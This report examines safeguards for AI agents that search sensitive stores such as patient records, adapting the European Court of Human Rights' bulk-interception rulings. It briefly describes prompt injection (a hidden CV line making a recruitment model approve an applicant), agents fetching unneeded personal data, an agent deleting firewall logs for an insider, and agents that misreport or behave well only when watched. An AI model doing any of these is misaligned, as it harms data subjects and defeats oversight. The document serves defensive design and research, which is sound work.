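# Safeguards for AI agents that search sensitive data stores

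## AI agents, private data stores and the ways a search can go wrong

An AI agent is an AI model that completes a task by choosing its own steps and carrying them out with tools, such as database queries. Many agents exist mainly to work with data. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) surveys the privacy research on such systems, including clinical agents that read patient records, analytics agents that read payroll and customer tables, and personal assistants that read private correspondence. A data store is any collection that an agent can search, such as a database, a document archive, a mailbox or a file system. The operator is the person or team that gives the agent its task. A data subject is a person whose information is in the store. Data subjects seldom learn that a search has included their records.

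Safeguards for these searches must set limits on what an agent may search, enforce those limits, record each query, and let someone check the record afterwards. Each of these tasks is harder with an agent than with a human clerk or an ordinary computer program because of how an agent searches.

### An invented health service

The running example in the rest of this report is a fictitious regional health service that holds records on 2 million patients. It uses agents to look for abnormal test results that nobody followed up, such as a high potassium reading that reached the ward after the patient had gone home. The agents run 40,000 queries a day, or about one every two seconds. Of these, 400 are named-person searches, which use something that identifies one individual, such as a name, a patient number or an email address. The other 39,600 look for patterns. A typical one retrieves all potassium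 results above a certain level from the past week with no repeat test since. It contains no identifying details and may return results for hundreds of people.

*Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* cites estimates that hospitals fail to follow up test results in between 1% and 22.9% of inpatient admissions. The range is wide because studies define follow-up differently, but even the low end means missed diagnoses in a large hospital. Hospitals have begun to use AI to address this problem. *An AI-Powered Precision Patient Tracking System for Interdepartmental Patient Identification and Recall* studies one such system, which is for cases where one department finds the abnormality and another has to treat it.

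Other medical search tools have a much narrower reach. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) is a study of Scout, a tool that staff at Duke Health, an American hospital system, use to search and summarise records. Between September 2025 and August 2026, each Scout task could cover only one patient's record. Staff therefore chose the patient before any search began, which removes many of the risks described below. An organisation that needs only one record at a time would do well to copy this design. The invented health service cannot, because nobody knows in advance whose results went astray.

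### How an agent searches a store

Suppose the operator asks for every patient with an abnormal kidney result in the past month and no follow-up. The request goes into the agent's context, the text that the model works on, along with standing instructions and a description of each tool the agent can call. The model writes a query, and a connector, the software that links the agent to the store, runs it and returns the matching records, which also go into the context. The model may then write another query, perhaps to see which patients have since had a repeat test, or stop and produce an output, such as a list for the kidney clinic. *Agentic-R* (2026), a paper on retrieval for search agents, describes the same cycle, in which the model reasons about what is still missing, writes a query based on that reasoning and takes in the passages that come back, repeating these steps until it has enough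 for an answer.

An agent often starts without knowing how the store is organised, so it uses many of its queries to find out. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) describes an agent that has to find unusual delivery delays in a logistics database. The agent has been told roughly what the tables cover but not their exact names or layout, so it sends small queries to learn what the columns contain. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) counted such queries in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*. They had OpenAI's o3 attempt 22 tasks twice each, and every task required data from two databases. An average run took 12.67 queries in SQL, the standard database language. In about seven of them the model explored tables and columns, in about four it attempted part of the final query, and in only 1.26 it attempted the whole of it.

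Newer models may need fewer probes, or they may send more. Either way, this exploration matters for privacy because it includes looking at sample rows, and in a patient database a sample row is somebody's medical record. An organisation that kept only the last query of each run would also have no record of most of the searching. At the average number of queries per task that Liu and colleagues measured, the health service's 40,000 daily queries would represent about 3,150 tasks.

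An organisation can protect privacy in a chatbot without tools by filtering only its final answer. Lahjouji and Colaco give five reasons why this fails for agents. An agent draws on many sources, each of which exposes data in its own way. Sensitive details pass through the queries, the returned rows and the agent's working notes before there is an answer to filter. Information the agent saves to memory in one session can appear in another user's session. The agent often has broader access than any single task requires. Every restriction on what it may see or report also makes its answers less useful, so privacy and usefulness have to be balanced repeatedly during the work.

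### What sets an agent apart from a clerk and from a program

Most obviously, an agent can make far more requests than a human searcher. Liu and colleagues put the theoretical rate for one agent at hundreds or thousands a second. The amount an agent reads matters at least as much. A clerk who gets 500 results opens a few, skims them and soon forgets most of what they said. A model processes every record that enters its context, and a team of agents can divide up a list too long for one. Limited human attention used to protect people whose records turned up in a search by accident, and agents remove most of that protection. The operator also sees less of the work. A simple question-and-answer interface issues one query, which the user could read. A more autonomous agent, as Lahjouji and Colaco point out, writes its own queries, chooses which sources to join and retrieves more than it reports,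 and nobody inspects the steps.

A programmer fixes an ordinary program's queries in advance, so a reviewer can read the code once, before it runs, and know what kinds of query it can send. An agent composes its queries as it runs. Security engineers usually rely on "least privilege", the rule that a system should have no more access than its work requires, but applying this rule requires knowing what the work will involve. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the industry how to apply the rule when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment.

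An agent also differs from a program in that the text it reads can redirect it. In prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruitment model to approve the application, which it does. This can happen because a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no firm boundary between the operator's instructions and a stranger's document, whereas a database engine handles commands and stored data differently. David C doubts that developers will ever fully fix this problem, and advises them to limit what a misled system can do. The health service constantly takes in text from outside, including referral letters, scanned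 forms and messages from patients.

Agents take more data than they need even when nobody is trying to mislead them. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 1,182 tasks on synthetic records and checked what each agent pulled into its context. Every task could be completed without taking extra data, and there was no attacker. In one illustration, the task needs a single vital sign, but the agent also fetches the patient's national ID number and home address. All ten agents took data they did not need, in 6.77% of cases for a small Llama model and 51.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks tended to take more unneeded data, though GPT-5.1 had the second-highest completion rate and did so in only 20.56% of cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave in a real hospital. The study also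 found that instructing the agents to take less removed only a small part of the problem, and this result is more likely to hold for newer models.

### Permission, authorisation and the query log

If instructions to the model are weak, the limits must be set elsewhere, which requires distinguishing authorisation from permission. NIST's glossary uses "authorization" both for a right to access a resource and for a senior official's decision that a system may operate. Here, authorisation means only the recorded decision that a deployment or task may go ahead, with its purpose, scope and expiry. For example, the health service might give an agent six months' authorisation to search laboratory results for missed follow-ups. A permission is the technical rule that determines whether a particular query or action succeeds, such as a database setting that blocks the agent from psychiatric notes.

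Software outside the model can apply such rules. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sits between an agent and its tools and sends each tool call to a separate server, which allows it, denies it or holds it for human review. An agent's permissions can differ from what it is authorised to do. For example, if a technician sets the agent up with a copy of a consultant's account, its queries for psychiatric notes will succeed even though no authorisation covers them.

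A query log records each search, who or what caused it, why, and which records came back. It holds more than an ordinary audit log, which NIST's *audit log* entry defines as a chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations. That definition does not require a reason for each access, and without one a reviewer can see that an agent opened a patient's file but cannot judge whether it should have. In after-the-fact review, someone who did not run or approve the searches examines them after they are completed.

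### Six threat models

A threat model is a stated assumption about who or what causes harm, with what access and what aim. Writing it down helps because a safeguard that works under one assumption may be useless under another. Strong passwords, for example, keep out strangers but not dishonest employees. Later sections test safeguards against six threat models.

1. Someone plants instructions in a document or message, and the agent that reads it follows them.
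2. An outsider steals the agent's credentials or compromises its connector, and then searches with the agent's access.
3. An operator with a legitimate account misuses the agent, for instance to look up a neighbour or a former partner.
4. An agent that nobody has attacked over-reaches, taking more data or using more access than its task needs because this helps to get the task done.
5. Several agents, or several queries from one agent, each keep to the rules and together produce something that no single one of them may.
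6. An agent hides or misreports what it did, or behaves well only when there are signs that someone is checking.

All six have a basis in guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Most also appear in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of risks from a large volunteer security project. That list has no separate entry for the dishonest operator, but the six agencies give an example in which an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the evidence because its permissions allow it.

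Harm by combination is the hardest of the six to detect from a single query. One query might return the birth dates and postcodes of patients with a certain diagnosis, and another the names of people with those birth dates and postcodes. Lahjouji and Colaco count this kind of leak as one of the two risks that existing controls cover least.

### The design question, and why bulk interception is a useful comparison

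The health service needs to let agents search 2 million records while ensuring that every search has a reason, stays within what somebody approved, and leaves a trace that someone outside the work can check. Staff cannot approve each query by hand, because at two minutes apiece, one day's queries would take more than 1,300 hours. Two people could review the 400 named-person searches, which would take about 13 hours, but the remaining 99% of queries reach far more patients and also need checking, even though they name nobody.

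One option is not to connect the agent. The six agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad access to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this rules out the health service's project. The advice deserves weight, and any authorisation process must allow for refusal. But missed test results also harm patients, so a hospital that declines to search for them is accepting a risk.

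Intelligence services faced a similar design problem before AI agents existed. In bulk interception, a state collects very large quantities of communications and then searches them. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, set out the safeguards that such a system needs. Bulk interception resembles the health service's search in three ways. Many of the people whose messages are intercepted are, in the court's words, "of no interest whatsoever" to the intelligence service, just as most of the 2 million patients have no forgotten test result. Software searches the data before any person reads it. And people can't object to a search they can't see, so their protection depends on procedures that work without their involvement.

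A hospital's search of its records is only partly like secret surveillance by a state. Patients know that the health service holds their records, and it holds them in order to treat them. The court ruled on secret state surveillance, not on hospitals or AI agents, and no court has ordered the scheme that the later sections build from its judgment. The most important practical difference is secrecy. An intelligence service can often argue that telling people about a search would defeat its purpose, but a hospital looking for missed test results can't.

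## What the European Court of Human Rights required of bulk interception

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. On 25 May 2021 the same 17 judges, sitting as the court's Grand Chamber, ruled on two complaints about bulk interception. In *Big Brother Watch*, campaign groups, journalists and others challenged the British system after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American and British surveillance. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), a Stockholm foundation that represents clients in human rights cases challenged the Swedish system. The judges found that both systems violated Article 8 of the Convention, the right to respect for private life and correspondence. The vote was unanimous against the United Kingdom and 15 to 2 against Sweden.

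In both cases, the court accepted that bulk interception could comply with Article 8 and concentrated on the safeguards around it. Article 8 allows a state to interfere with privacy if it acts in accordance with the law, pursues a legitimate aim such as national security, and does only what is "necessary in a democratic society" (para. 332). The court applied the same general test to both countries, in largely the same words (paras. 322–364 of the British judgment).

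The British system shows the kind of searching the judges had in mind. Internet traffic travels mainly through undersea cables, which carry about 100,000 channels, or bearers. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, tapped a small share of these bearers. One of its systems compared the traffic with a list of selectors, the court's word for search terms, such as a known target's email address, then kept what matched and discarded the rest. A second system, used on even fewer bearers, discarded the material least likely to be useful and ran complex queries on the remainder to build an index. Analysts could open only indexed material, and they read very little of what the agency collected (paras 16–18).

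### Four stages of growing intrusion

The European Court of Human Rights described bulk interception as a gradual process with four stages (para. 325):

1. The service intercepts communications, together with data about them such as who contacted whom, and keeps them for an initial period.
2. It applies selectors to what it has kept.
3. Analysts examine the communications that the selectors picked out.
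4. The service keeps the data and uses the "final product", for instance in an intelligence report, and may share it with others.

The court added that real systems do not always keep the stages apart or follow them in this order.

The court held that Article 8 applies at all four stages, rejecting the British government's argument that the only meaningful interference with privacy came when somebody selected a message for examination (para. 324). Storing information about someone's private life is itself an interference, even if the data are in a code that only a computer and a few specialists can read (para. 330). The interference becomes more serious as the process advances. The court thought that intercepting messages and immediately discarding some of them was not "particularly significant". Searches may begin to target individuals at the second stage, which is mostly automated. The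 need for safeguards is greatest at the end, when someone analyses information about a particular person or reads what that person wrote (paras 327–331).

The court also assessed the searching of data about communications against the same safeguards as the searching of content, though it allowed the detailed rules to differ (paras 363–364). It did so because the content of a message may be encrypted or reveal little, while records of contacts, locations and browsing can together give an intimate picture of a person's life, especially when an intelligence service holds them in bulk (para. 342).

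### Why the rules for tapping a suspect's phone did not fit

Most of the court's earlier cases concerned targeted interception, where the police listen to a particular suspect. The court had developed six minimum requirements for these cases. The law had to state which offences could justify interception, which categories of people it could affect, how long it could last, how officials should examine, use and store the results, what precautions they should take when passing them on, and when they had to erase them (para. 335). In 2006 and 2008 the court also applied these requirements to bulk interception in Germany and the United Kingdom. By 2021 it had decided that this approach was no longer adequate, because people lived much more of their lives online and it had never directly addressed the difference between the two kinds of surveillance in its earlier judgments (paras 341–343).

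The Court identified three differences between bulk and targeted interception. Bulk interception mostly concerns international traffic, and often the communications of people outside the state's territory. States seem to use it mainly to gather foreign intelligence and to detect cyberattacks, espionage and terrorism, whereas the targeted interception cases had mostly concerned criminal investigations. When a service uses bulk interception against one person, it applies a strong selector, meaning one that points to an individual, to traffic it has collected in bulk, rather than monitoring that person's phone or computer (paras 344–346).

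Requiring the law to list offences and categories of people makes sense when there is a crime and a suspect, but a service looking for unidentified threats has neither. The court also found the usual requirement of "reasonable suspicion" less relevant because bulk interception is in principle preventive (para. 348). The invented health service is in a similar position.

The court kept the other four requirements and required the law to state clearly the grounds for bulk interception and the circumstances in which an individual's communications could be intercepted. It also said that supervision and review mattered more for bulk interception than for targeted interception, because the power is easy to abuse and much of its use is secret (para. 349). It gave states wide discretion to decide whether they needed such a system, but less in how they ran it (para. 347).

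### End-to-end safeguards

The court required "end-to-end safeguards" (para. 350). At every stage, the state must assess whether the step is necessary and proportionate, meaning that the benefit justifies the intrusion. An independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, when the intelligence service defines its object and scope. The operation must be supervised while it runs and independently reviewed afterwards.

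The authorising body must be independent of the executive, the branch of the state that includes ministers and intelligence services. It does not have to be a court, although the judges called judicial authorisation an important safeguard (para. 351). It must also know the purpose of the interception and the bearers or routes that the service is likely to tap, so that it can judge whether the service has chosen more of them than it needs (para. 352).

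The British and Dutch governments argued that having to explain selectors, or search terms, to the authorising body in advance would seriously restrict the effectiveness of bulk interception, and a British tribunal had called the idea "entirely unrealistic" (para. 353). The court accepted that it may not be feasible to list every selector, because services use a large number of them, need flexibility in choosing them, and may express them as technical strings of letters and numbers. But because selectors determine whose messages an analyst may eventually read, the court required the authorisation to identify at least the types or categories of selectors that the service will use (para. 354).

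The service must justify every strong selector linked to an identifiable person, not just its category, as necessary and proportionate, and record the justification "scrupulously". Someone must then check that justification separately and objectively before the selector is used (para. 355). The person who checks it may work for the same agency as the analyst. Several judges thought this too weak.

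The European Court of Human Rights required an independent authority to supervise each step of bulk interception, from the first authorisation and its renewals to the choice of selectors and the storage, sharing and deletion of the results. The intelligence services must keep detailed records at each stage so that this authority can assess necessity and proportionality for itself (para. 356). In the Swedish case, the court added that the law itself must require these records, including a record of all selectors used (para. 311 of that judgment).

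Finally, anyone who suspects that a service has intercepted their communications must have an effective remedy (para. 357). The court did not require states to notify people, reasoning that a national security exception could leave a duty to notify with no practical effect, and that a service often does not know where a foreign target is. A system that lets anyone complain, whether or not they have received a notice, may protect people better (para. 358). But a state that does not notify people must provide a body independent of the executive, with a fair procedure that hears both sides as far as possible. The body's decisions must include reasons and be binding, so that it can stop unlawful interception and have unlawfully obtained material destroyed (para. 359).

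### The eight criteria and transfers to others

To test a particular country's system, the court asks whether national law clearly defines eight things (para. 361):

1. the grounds on which an authority may approve bulk interception;
2. the circumstances in which a service may intercept an individual's communications;
3. the procedure for granting authorisation;
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material;
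5. the precautions for passing the material to others;
6. the limits on how long interception and storage may last, and the circumstances in which the service must erase and destroy material;
7. how an independent authority supervises compliance, and its powers when it finds a breach;
8. how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and its powers when it finds a breach.

The court had long required precautions for passing on intercepted material but had never explained what they should be. It did so in this judgment because some states were regularly sharing material with foreign partners and even giving them direct access to their systems (para. 362). A state may send abroad only material that it has collected and stored in line with the Convention, and it must set out in law when it may do so. It must make sure that the recipient can prevent abuse, store the material securely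 and restrict further disclosure, though the recipient's protections need not match its own. Confidential material, such as a journalist's, needs stronger safeguards. Transfers must also be subject to independent control.

The court was more lenient about material received from foreign intelligence services. By 12 votes to 5, it found no violation in the British rules for obtaining intercepted communications from them, which did not require independent authorisation in advance. One of the five dissenters, Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, gave the example of a message between two Londoners that travels through an American server. If GCHQ intercepts it on the cable, an independent body must have authorised the interception. If the American National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts it at the other end of the same cable and gives GCHQ a copy, no independent authorisation is required (para. 52 of his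 opinion). His objection is hard to answer from the point of view of the people who wrote the messages, since GCHQ gets the same text either way.

### Where the British system failed

The European Court of Human Rights found three fundamental deficiencies in the British system, all in the checks that should come before a search (para. 425). It examined the system under a law from 2000, which Parliament had since replaced.

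The first deficiency was that a government minister, the Secretary of State, issued the warrants. More than one official reviewed each application before it reached the minister, who had to consider whether the interception was necessary and whether less intrusive means would do. The court called this internal review valuable, but a minister is not independent of the executive (paras 377–379). Judge Pinto de Albuquerque noted that in 2016 the authorities issued 3,007 interception warrants and the Secretary of State refused only five requests, which he took as proof of rubber-stamping (footnote 136 of his opinion). But officials and lawyers scrutinised applications first and may have stopped or improved the weak ones, so an outsider cannot tell whether the few refusals reflect rubber-stamping or earlier screening.

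Applications also did not have to state which categories of selectors the agency planned to use, so nobody could assess, when the warrant was issued, whether searching with those selectors was necessary and proportionate (para. 381).

The third failure is the most instructive because GCHQ already required analysts to justify their searches. An analyst who added a selector had to choose text from a drop-down menu and then explain in free text why the search was necessary and proportionate. GCHQ kept these explanations in a searchable, auditable record. The Interception of Communications Commissioner, an independent supervisor who had to have been a senior judge, inspected them and wrote in 2016 that he "was impressed by the quality of the statements" (para. 381). The court still found the arrangement inadequate for strong selectors linked to identifiable people, because nobody other than the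 analyst had to approve these selectors before use (para. 383).

The minister also issued a certificate listing the kinds of intercepted material analysts could examine. Its descriptions, such as "material providing intelligence on terrorism", were so general that they did little to limit what analysts could choose. The court said this generality made the gaps in the control of selectors worse (paras 386–387).

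Later checks were much stronger. In 2016 the Commissioner's office inspected 970 warrants, equal to 61% of those in force at the end of the year (para. 409). Anyone who believed they had been under surveillance could complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which could see secret documents, cancel warrants, order the destruction of records and award compensation (para. 413). The court praised both institutions but concluded that they could not make up for the safeguards missing at the start (para. 425).

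### Where the Swedish system failed

Sweden had nearly the opposite problem. The three defects the European Court of Human Rights identified there came after the authorisation and search stages (para. 369). Sweden's signals intelligence agency, the National Defence Radio Establishment, normally had to obtain a permit from a special court before each mission, which the European Court regarded as a significant safeguard (para. 302). According to the government, the agency also logged every search analysts made. For searches of collections containing personal data, the log included the selectors, the time, the analyst's name and the reason for the search (para. 309).

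One fairly minor shortcoming was that Swedish law had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, such as some of an organisation's correspondence. The court thought the potential harm was limited because other rules already covered personal data and several other kinds of material (paras 342 and 370).

The court found a more serious problem in the rules on sending material abroad. The agency could share intelligence with foreign partners when this was in the national interest, and the law did not require it to weigh the effect on anyone's privacy. It could therefore send highly private information that had hardly any intelligence value. The agency also did not have to check how the recipient would protect the material. The government replied that intelligence services' shared interest in secrecy limits the risk of abuse in practice. The court did not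 accept this as a safeguard (paras 326–328), and a partner that keeps material secret can still misuse it.

Sweden also lacked an effective review after the event. The Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate supervised the agency's operations, gave the agency access to the bearers covered by its permit, and examined its selectors and its destruction of data. The inspectorate also investigated complaints from the public, so it could have to judge searches it had supervised. The court saw a risk that it would overlook a mistake to avoid criticism (para. 359). The National Audit Office could audit the inspectorate, but there was no evidence that it had ever examined how the inspectorate handled complaints (para. 360).

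Secrecy made this conflict of interest worse, because complainants learned only that an investigation had taken place. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque counted 132 investigations, none of which ended in the complainant's favour (para. 17 of his Swedish opinion). Without published reasons, there was no way to tell whether this was because the system was lawful or because the inspectorate did not look hard. The court said that reasoned decisions also give public guidance on what the rules mean, and it cited the British tribunal as evidence that a state can issue such decisions without endangering security (paras 361–363).

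### How the court weighed strengths against weaknesses

The European Court of Human Rights makes a "global assessment" of a country's whole bulk interception system, covering what the law says, how the system works in practice and any evidence of actual abuse (para. 360). One weak safeguard does not automatically make the system fail, because stronger safeguards elsewhere can make up for it.

In both judgments, the court accepted that other safeguards could make up for a weakness in one area. The United Kingdom permitted interception on broad grounds, but the court said that such a system could still comply if it had enough other guarantees (para. 370). In Sweden, only the agency's internal instructions required it to keep search logs. The court called this "undoubtedly a shortcoming", but the oversight bodies covered all of the agency's work, and the judges saw no reason to think that the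 agency did not keep the logs (para. 311 of the Swedish judgment). Swedish law also did not expressly require the agency to end a mission that was no longer needed. On this point the court relied on supervision and on the fact that permits expired after six months at most (paras 332–336).

The court generally let good supervision compensate for a rule that was incomplete or in the wrong document, but not for the lack of a check on one of the most intrusive steps, such as a search for a named person or a transfer abroad. It gave one reason for this in the Swedish case. The inspectorate's job was to check whether the agency obeyed the law, and since no law required the agency to consider privacy before sharing material, the inspectorate had no such duty to enforce (para. 329).

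The Swedish judgment also shows that approval at the outset, even by a court, is not enough. Because intrusion grows as the process advances, the European Court found that a weak final review did not meet its requirement of end-to-end safeguards (para. 372).

### What the two countries changed

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises how states carry out the court's judgments, closed the British case on 11 December 2024. According to the Council's *United Kingdom*, a notice published that month, a 2016 law had already introduced a "double lock", under which a Secretary of State authorises a warrant and a senior judge must approve it before it takes effect. GCHQ's analysts can also no longer approve their own searches for new targets. Before an analyst uses a strong selector for an identifiable person whom the agency has not approved before, an "approver" must confirm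 that the targeting is necessary and proportionate.

Sweden's parliament adopted its reform on 29 May 2024. The new rules on destruction and foreign transfers took effect on 1 July 2024, according to the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Action Report* (2024). The agency must now immediately destroy material that it judges insignificant to its mission, whether or not it contains personal data. It may not send personal data abroad if doing so would disproportionately breach someone's privacy.

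In Sweden, a new body has handled individual complaints since 1 January 2025. It has six members, and its chair and deputy chair must be current or former permanent judges or have equivalent legal experience. It gives complainants reasons, and it can end the collection of their messages or order the destruction of records if the collection broke the terms of the permit. The body sits inside the old inspectorate and shares its secretariat, but the inspectorate's board has no say in its decisions. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs defended this arrangement on the grounds that there were only about 10 to 15 complaints a year and that a very small separate authority could lose its expertise whenever someone left.

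This addresses the court's main concern by separating the people who decide complaints from those who supervise the agency. It addresses procedure less fully, because the legislation has no rules on hearings or on complainants taking part, and the new body decides how much of its reasoning it can disclose without breaching secrecy. The Committee of Ministers nevertheless considered the reform sufficient and ended its supervision at its meeting of 10–12 June 2025, as the Council of Europe's *Sweden* (2025) records.

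### The objection that procedure legitimises mass surveillance

The most serious criticism of the judgments is that the court accepted mass surveillance as long as it came with procedural safeguards. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, who voted to find violations in both cases but rejected most of the reasoning, made this criticism most forcefully. He wrote that the court had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe" (para. 60 of his British opinion). He argued that the court had assumed, without seeing the evidence, that untargeted interception was unavoidable. The British government had not told the court how many selectors GCHQ used, how many bearers it tapped or exactly how it chose them (paras 4–5). By his count, 23 European states prohibited untargeted bulk interception explicitly or by implication, while seven practised it (para. 11). He also accused the majority of confusing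 usefulness with necessity (para. 58).

Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak made a narrower argument, which is probably more useful to anyone designing safeguards. They thought the eight criteria were sensible, but noted that most of them require a state to define its rules without specifying what the rules must contain (paras 14–16 of their opinion in the British case). This also weakens prior authorisation, because an authoriser who checks a proposed search against a vague standard has little reason to refuse it (para. 22). For strong selectors, they proposed that a service should have to show an objective observer that the targeted person may be involved in activities against a specific national security interest, or may be in contact with people who are (para. 20).

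The same three judges wanted a judge to approve these selectors beforehand. They doubted that someone who had organisational ties to the requesting analyst, and perhaps felt loyal to them as a colleague, could assess the request impartially (paras 23–24). They also argued that because a minimum safeguard is by definition mandatory, a state should not be able to make up for the lack of one with strengths elsewhere (para. 15).

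The majority first noted that terrorists, traffickers and hostile states use technology that helps them avoid detection, and that some dangers, such as cyberattacks, exist only in digital form (para. 323). The judges also relied on the United Kingdom's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who had examined a great deal of secret material and concluded that no combination of targeted interception, human sources and commercial cyber-defence products could replace bulk interception (para. 424). In the Swedish case, the European Court of Human Rights added that its role was to review each country's arrangements, which differ widely, and not to prescribe an ideal model (para. 366).

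Some opponents of the existing systems accepted this approach. Fredrik Bergman heads Centrum för rättvisa, the foundation that won the Swedish case. In its press release on the day of the judgment, *European Court of Human Rights*, he said that surveillance plays "a vital role in keeping us safe" but needs robust safeguards. Judges Kjølbro and Wennerström thought the court had gone too far. They voted against finding a violation by Sweden and did not endorse the majority's findings on foreign transfers and later review.

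As critics rightly point out, the court did not establish for itself that bulk interception works. It relied on a reviewer who had seen evidence the court had not seen, and Judge Pinto de Albuquerque cited Council of Europe bodies that had found mass surveillance ineffective against terrorism (para. 11). The court gave states wide discretion, on grounds of national security, over whether to intercept in bulk. Others who borrow the safeguards may not have those grounds. A hospital, for example, does not, and it has less need of them because it can count how many forgotten test results a search finds and publish the number. It can therefore be expected to show that the search is worth making before anyone considers how to supervise it.

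## Applying the court's four stages to an AI agent

The European Court of Human Rights divided bulk interception into four stages with human analysts in mind, so the stages need some adaptation for an AI agent. They become connection, search, reading and use.

Connection, when a data store becomes reachable by the agent, takes the place of interception. The health service already holds its patients' records, so it collects nothing new when it gives an agent a login to the laboratory database. But the login determines which records any later query can return, much as the choice of cables determines which messages an intelligence service can search. The kind of data also matters at this stage. For *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) interviewed 14 officials and lawyers, one of whom thought medical records far more intrusive to process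 than an electoral register, whatever analysis was done. Connection can also require processing before anyone asks a question. For an agent to search letters by meaning, software must process every letter to build an index.

A search happens when a query runs, such as the request for high potassium results with no repeat test. The database matches the records, and neither the model nor any person has to see one yet. Reading begins when content reaches the model or a person. The agent reads when the matching rows enter its context, and a nurse may later open the files of the patients it lists.

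The use stage covers what happens to the results afterwards, such as sending a list to the kidney clinic or saving a note to the agent's memory. An agent may also act on the results itself, for example by booking a blood test.

An agent searches and reads many times in one task, so a single check of necessity and proportionality at the start works only if it sets limits that apply to every later query. Otherwise, software has to repeat the check during the task.

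### The eight criteria as questions for a deployer

The court's eight criteria concern what national law defines. A hospital or company can't pass laws, so it has to answer the equivalent questions in its own written rules and, where possible, enforce those rules in software.

| What the law must define | Question for the deployer | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grounds for interception | What specific problem justifies letting an agent search this store? | A written purpose in the authorisation |
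| 2. Circumstances in which it may affect an individual | Whose records, and which parts of them, can a query reach? | Permissions on the connector and the database |
| 3. Authorisation procedure | Who can refuse the deployment, and are they independent of the team that wants it? | Independent sign-off before connection |
| 4. Selecting, examining and using material | What may the agent search for, read and do with the results? | Approved types of query, and a separate check before each named-person search |
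| 5. Passing material to others | Who may receive results, including companies that run the model? | A list of permitted recipients and a filter on what leaves |
| 6. Duration, storage and erasure | When does access end, and when do results, transcripts and agent memory disappear? | An expiry date and automatic deletion |
| 7. Independent supervision | Who can watch the searches while the agent runs, and stop it? | A query log and the power to suspend the agent |
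| 8. Independent review afterwards | Who examines completed searches, and who hears complaints? | After-the-fact review and a complaints body that can order remedies |

A vague answer such as "improving patient care" would justify almost any query, whereas a specific one such as "finding abnormal blood results from the past 90 days with no repeat test or appointment" would rule most of them out. The fifth question also comes up earlier than it did for the intelligence services. If an outside company runs the model on its own servers, every record that enters the context has already left the hospital.

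### Where the comparison breaks down

GCHQ's systems did not let an analyst open any material that a search had selected until the analyst had recorded why access was necessary and proportionate (para. 294). An ordinary agent has no such check. Matching rows go straight into its context, so the court's second and third stages become one step.

The point at which reading starts matters because the court wanted the strongest safeguards at the end of the process. If reading starts only when a person looks, an agent could go through all 2 million records under the lighter safeguards for automated searching, and the strictest ones would apply only to the short list it produced. If reading starts when the model takes in the text, the strictest safeguards apply to nearly every query. The choice between these definitions depends on whether a machine intrudes on anyone's privacy by reading a record.

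### The case that machine reading is a lesser intrusion

To support its view that privacy hardly suffered before messages were selected for examination, the British government compared the unselected ones to an "amorphous soup" of data that it kept for a few days at most (para. 288). The general argument has four steps:

1. People lose privacy when somebody learns something about them.
2. Software that sifts records does not learn anything in this sense.
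3. The sifting means that people read fewer records than they otherwise would.
4. Machine reading that no person sees therefore intrudes little, and may reduce intrusion overall.

Richard Posner, then an American appeals judge, defended the second and third steps in a newspaper article that Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself* (2005) quotes and disputes. He wrote that initial sifting does not invade privacy, because "a computer is not a sentient being", and that it keeps most private data away from intelligence officers. David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, made the more practical argument that computers do not get curious and nobody can bribe, blackmail or trick them, according to Open Rights Group's *Automate and chill*.

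English judges have given the argument some support. In 2020 the Court of Appeal considered police cameras in South Wales that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. It said the cameras had a negligible effect on the claimant's privacy, and that a negligible effect carries no more weight because many people experience it. The claimant won his appeal on other grounds. Critics reply that such a system puts a whole population under surveillance, and Janjeva and colleagues regard the question as open.

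Two of these points don't apply well to agents. Omand's confidence no longer holds, because agents can be tricked through prompt injection and also collect data they don't need when nobody has tricked them. The face-matching ruling concerned a system that could output only a match or no match, whereas an agent that has read a medical record can repeat any part of it. The third step is sounder, since a nurse who checks ten flagged files sees less than one who checks 500. But making files easier to read also encourages more searching. According to Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* (2025), AI could let investigations cover far more people than was possible before.

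### The case that machine reading already intrudes

Opponents usually start with the first step. A writer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that people fear the consequences of exposure, whether or not a conscious mind is involved. People speak freely in front of strangers who don't understand their language, even though the strangers are conscious. In *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?*, Chopra and White conclude that the legal question depends on what the machine is able and empowered to do with the information, and that it is irrelevant that only a machine had access. They also expect the law increasingly to treat a company as knowing what its software has learned. A hospital whose agent read a dangerous result and failed to report it might then struggle to claim ignorance of the result.

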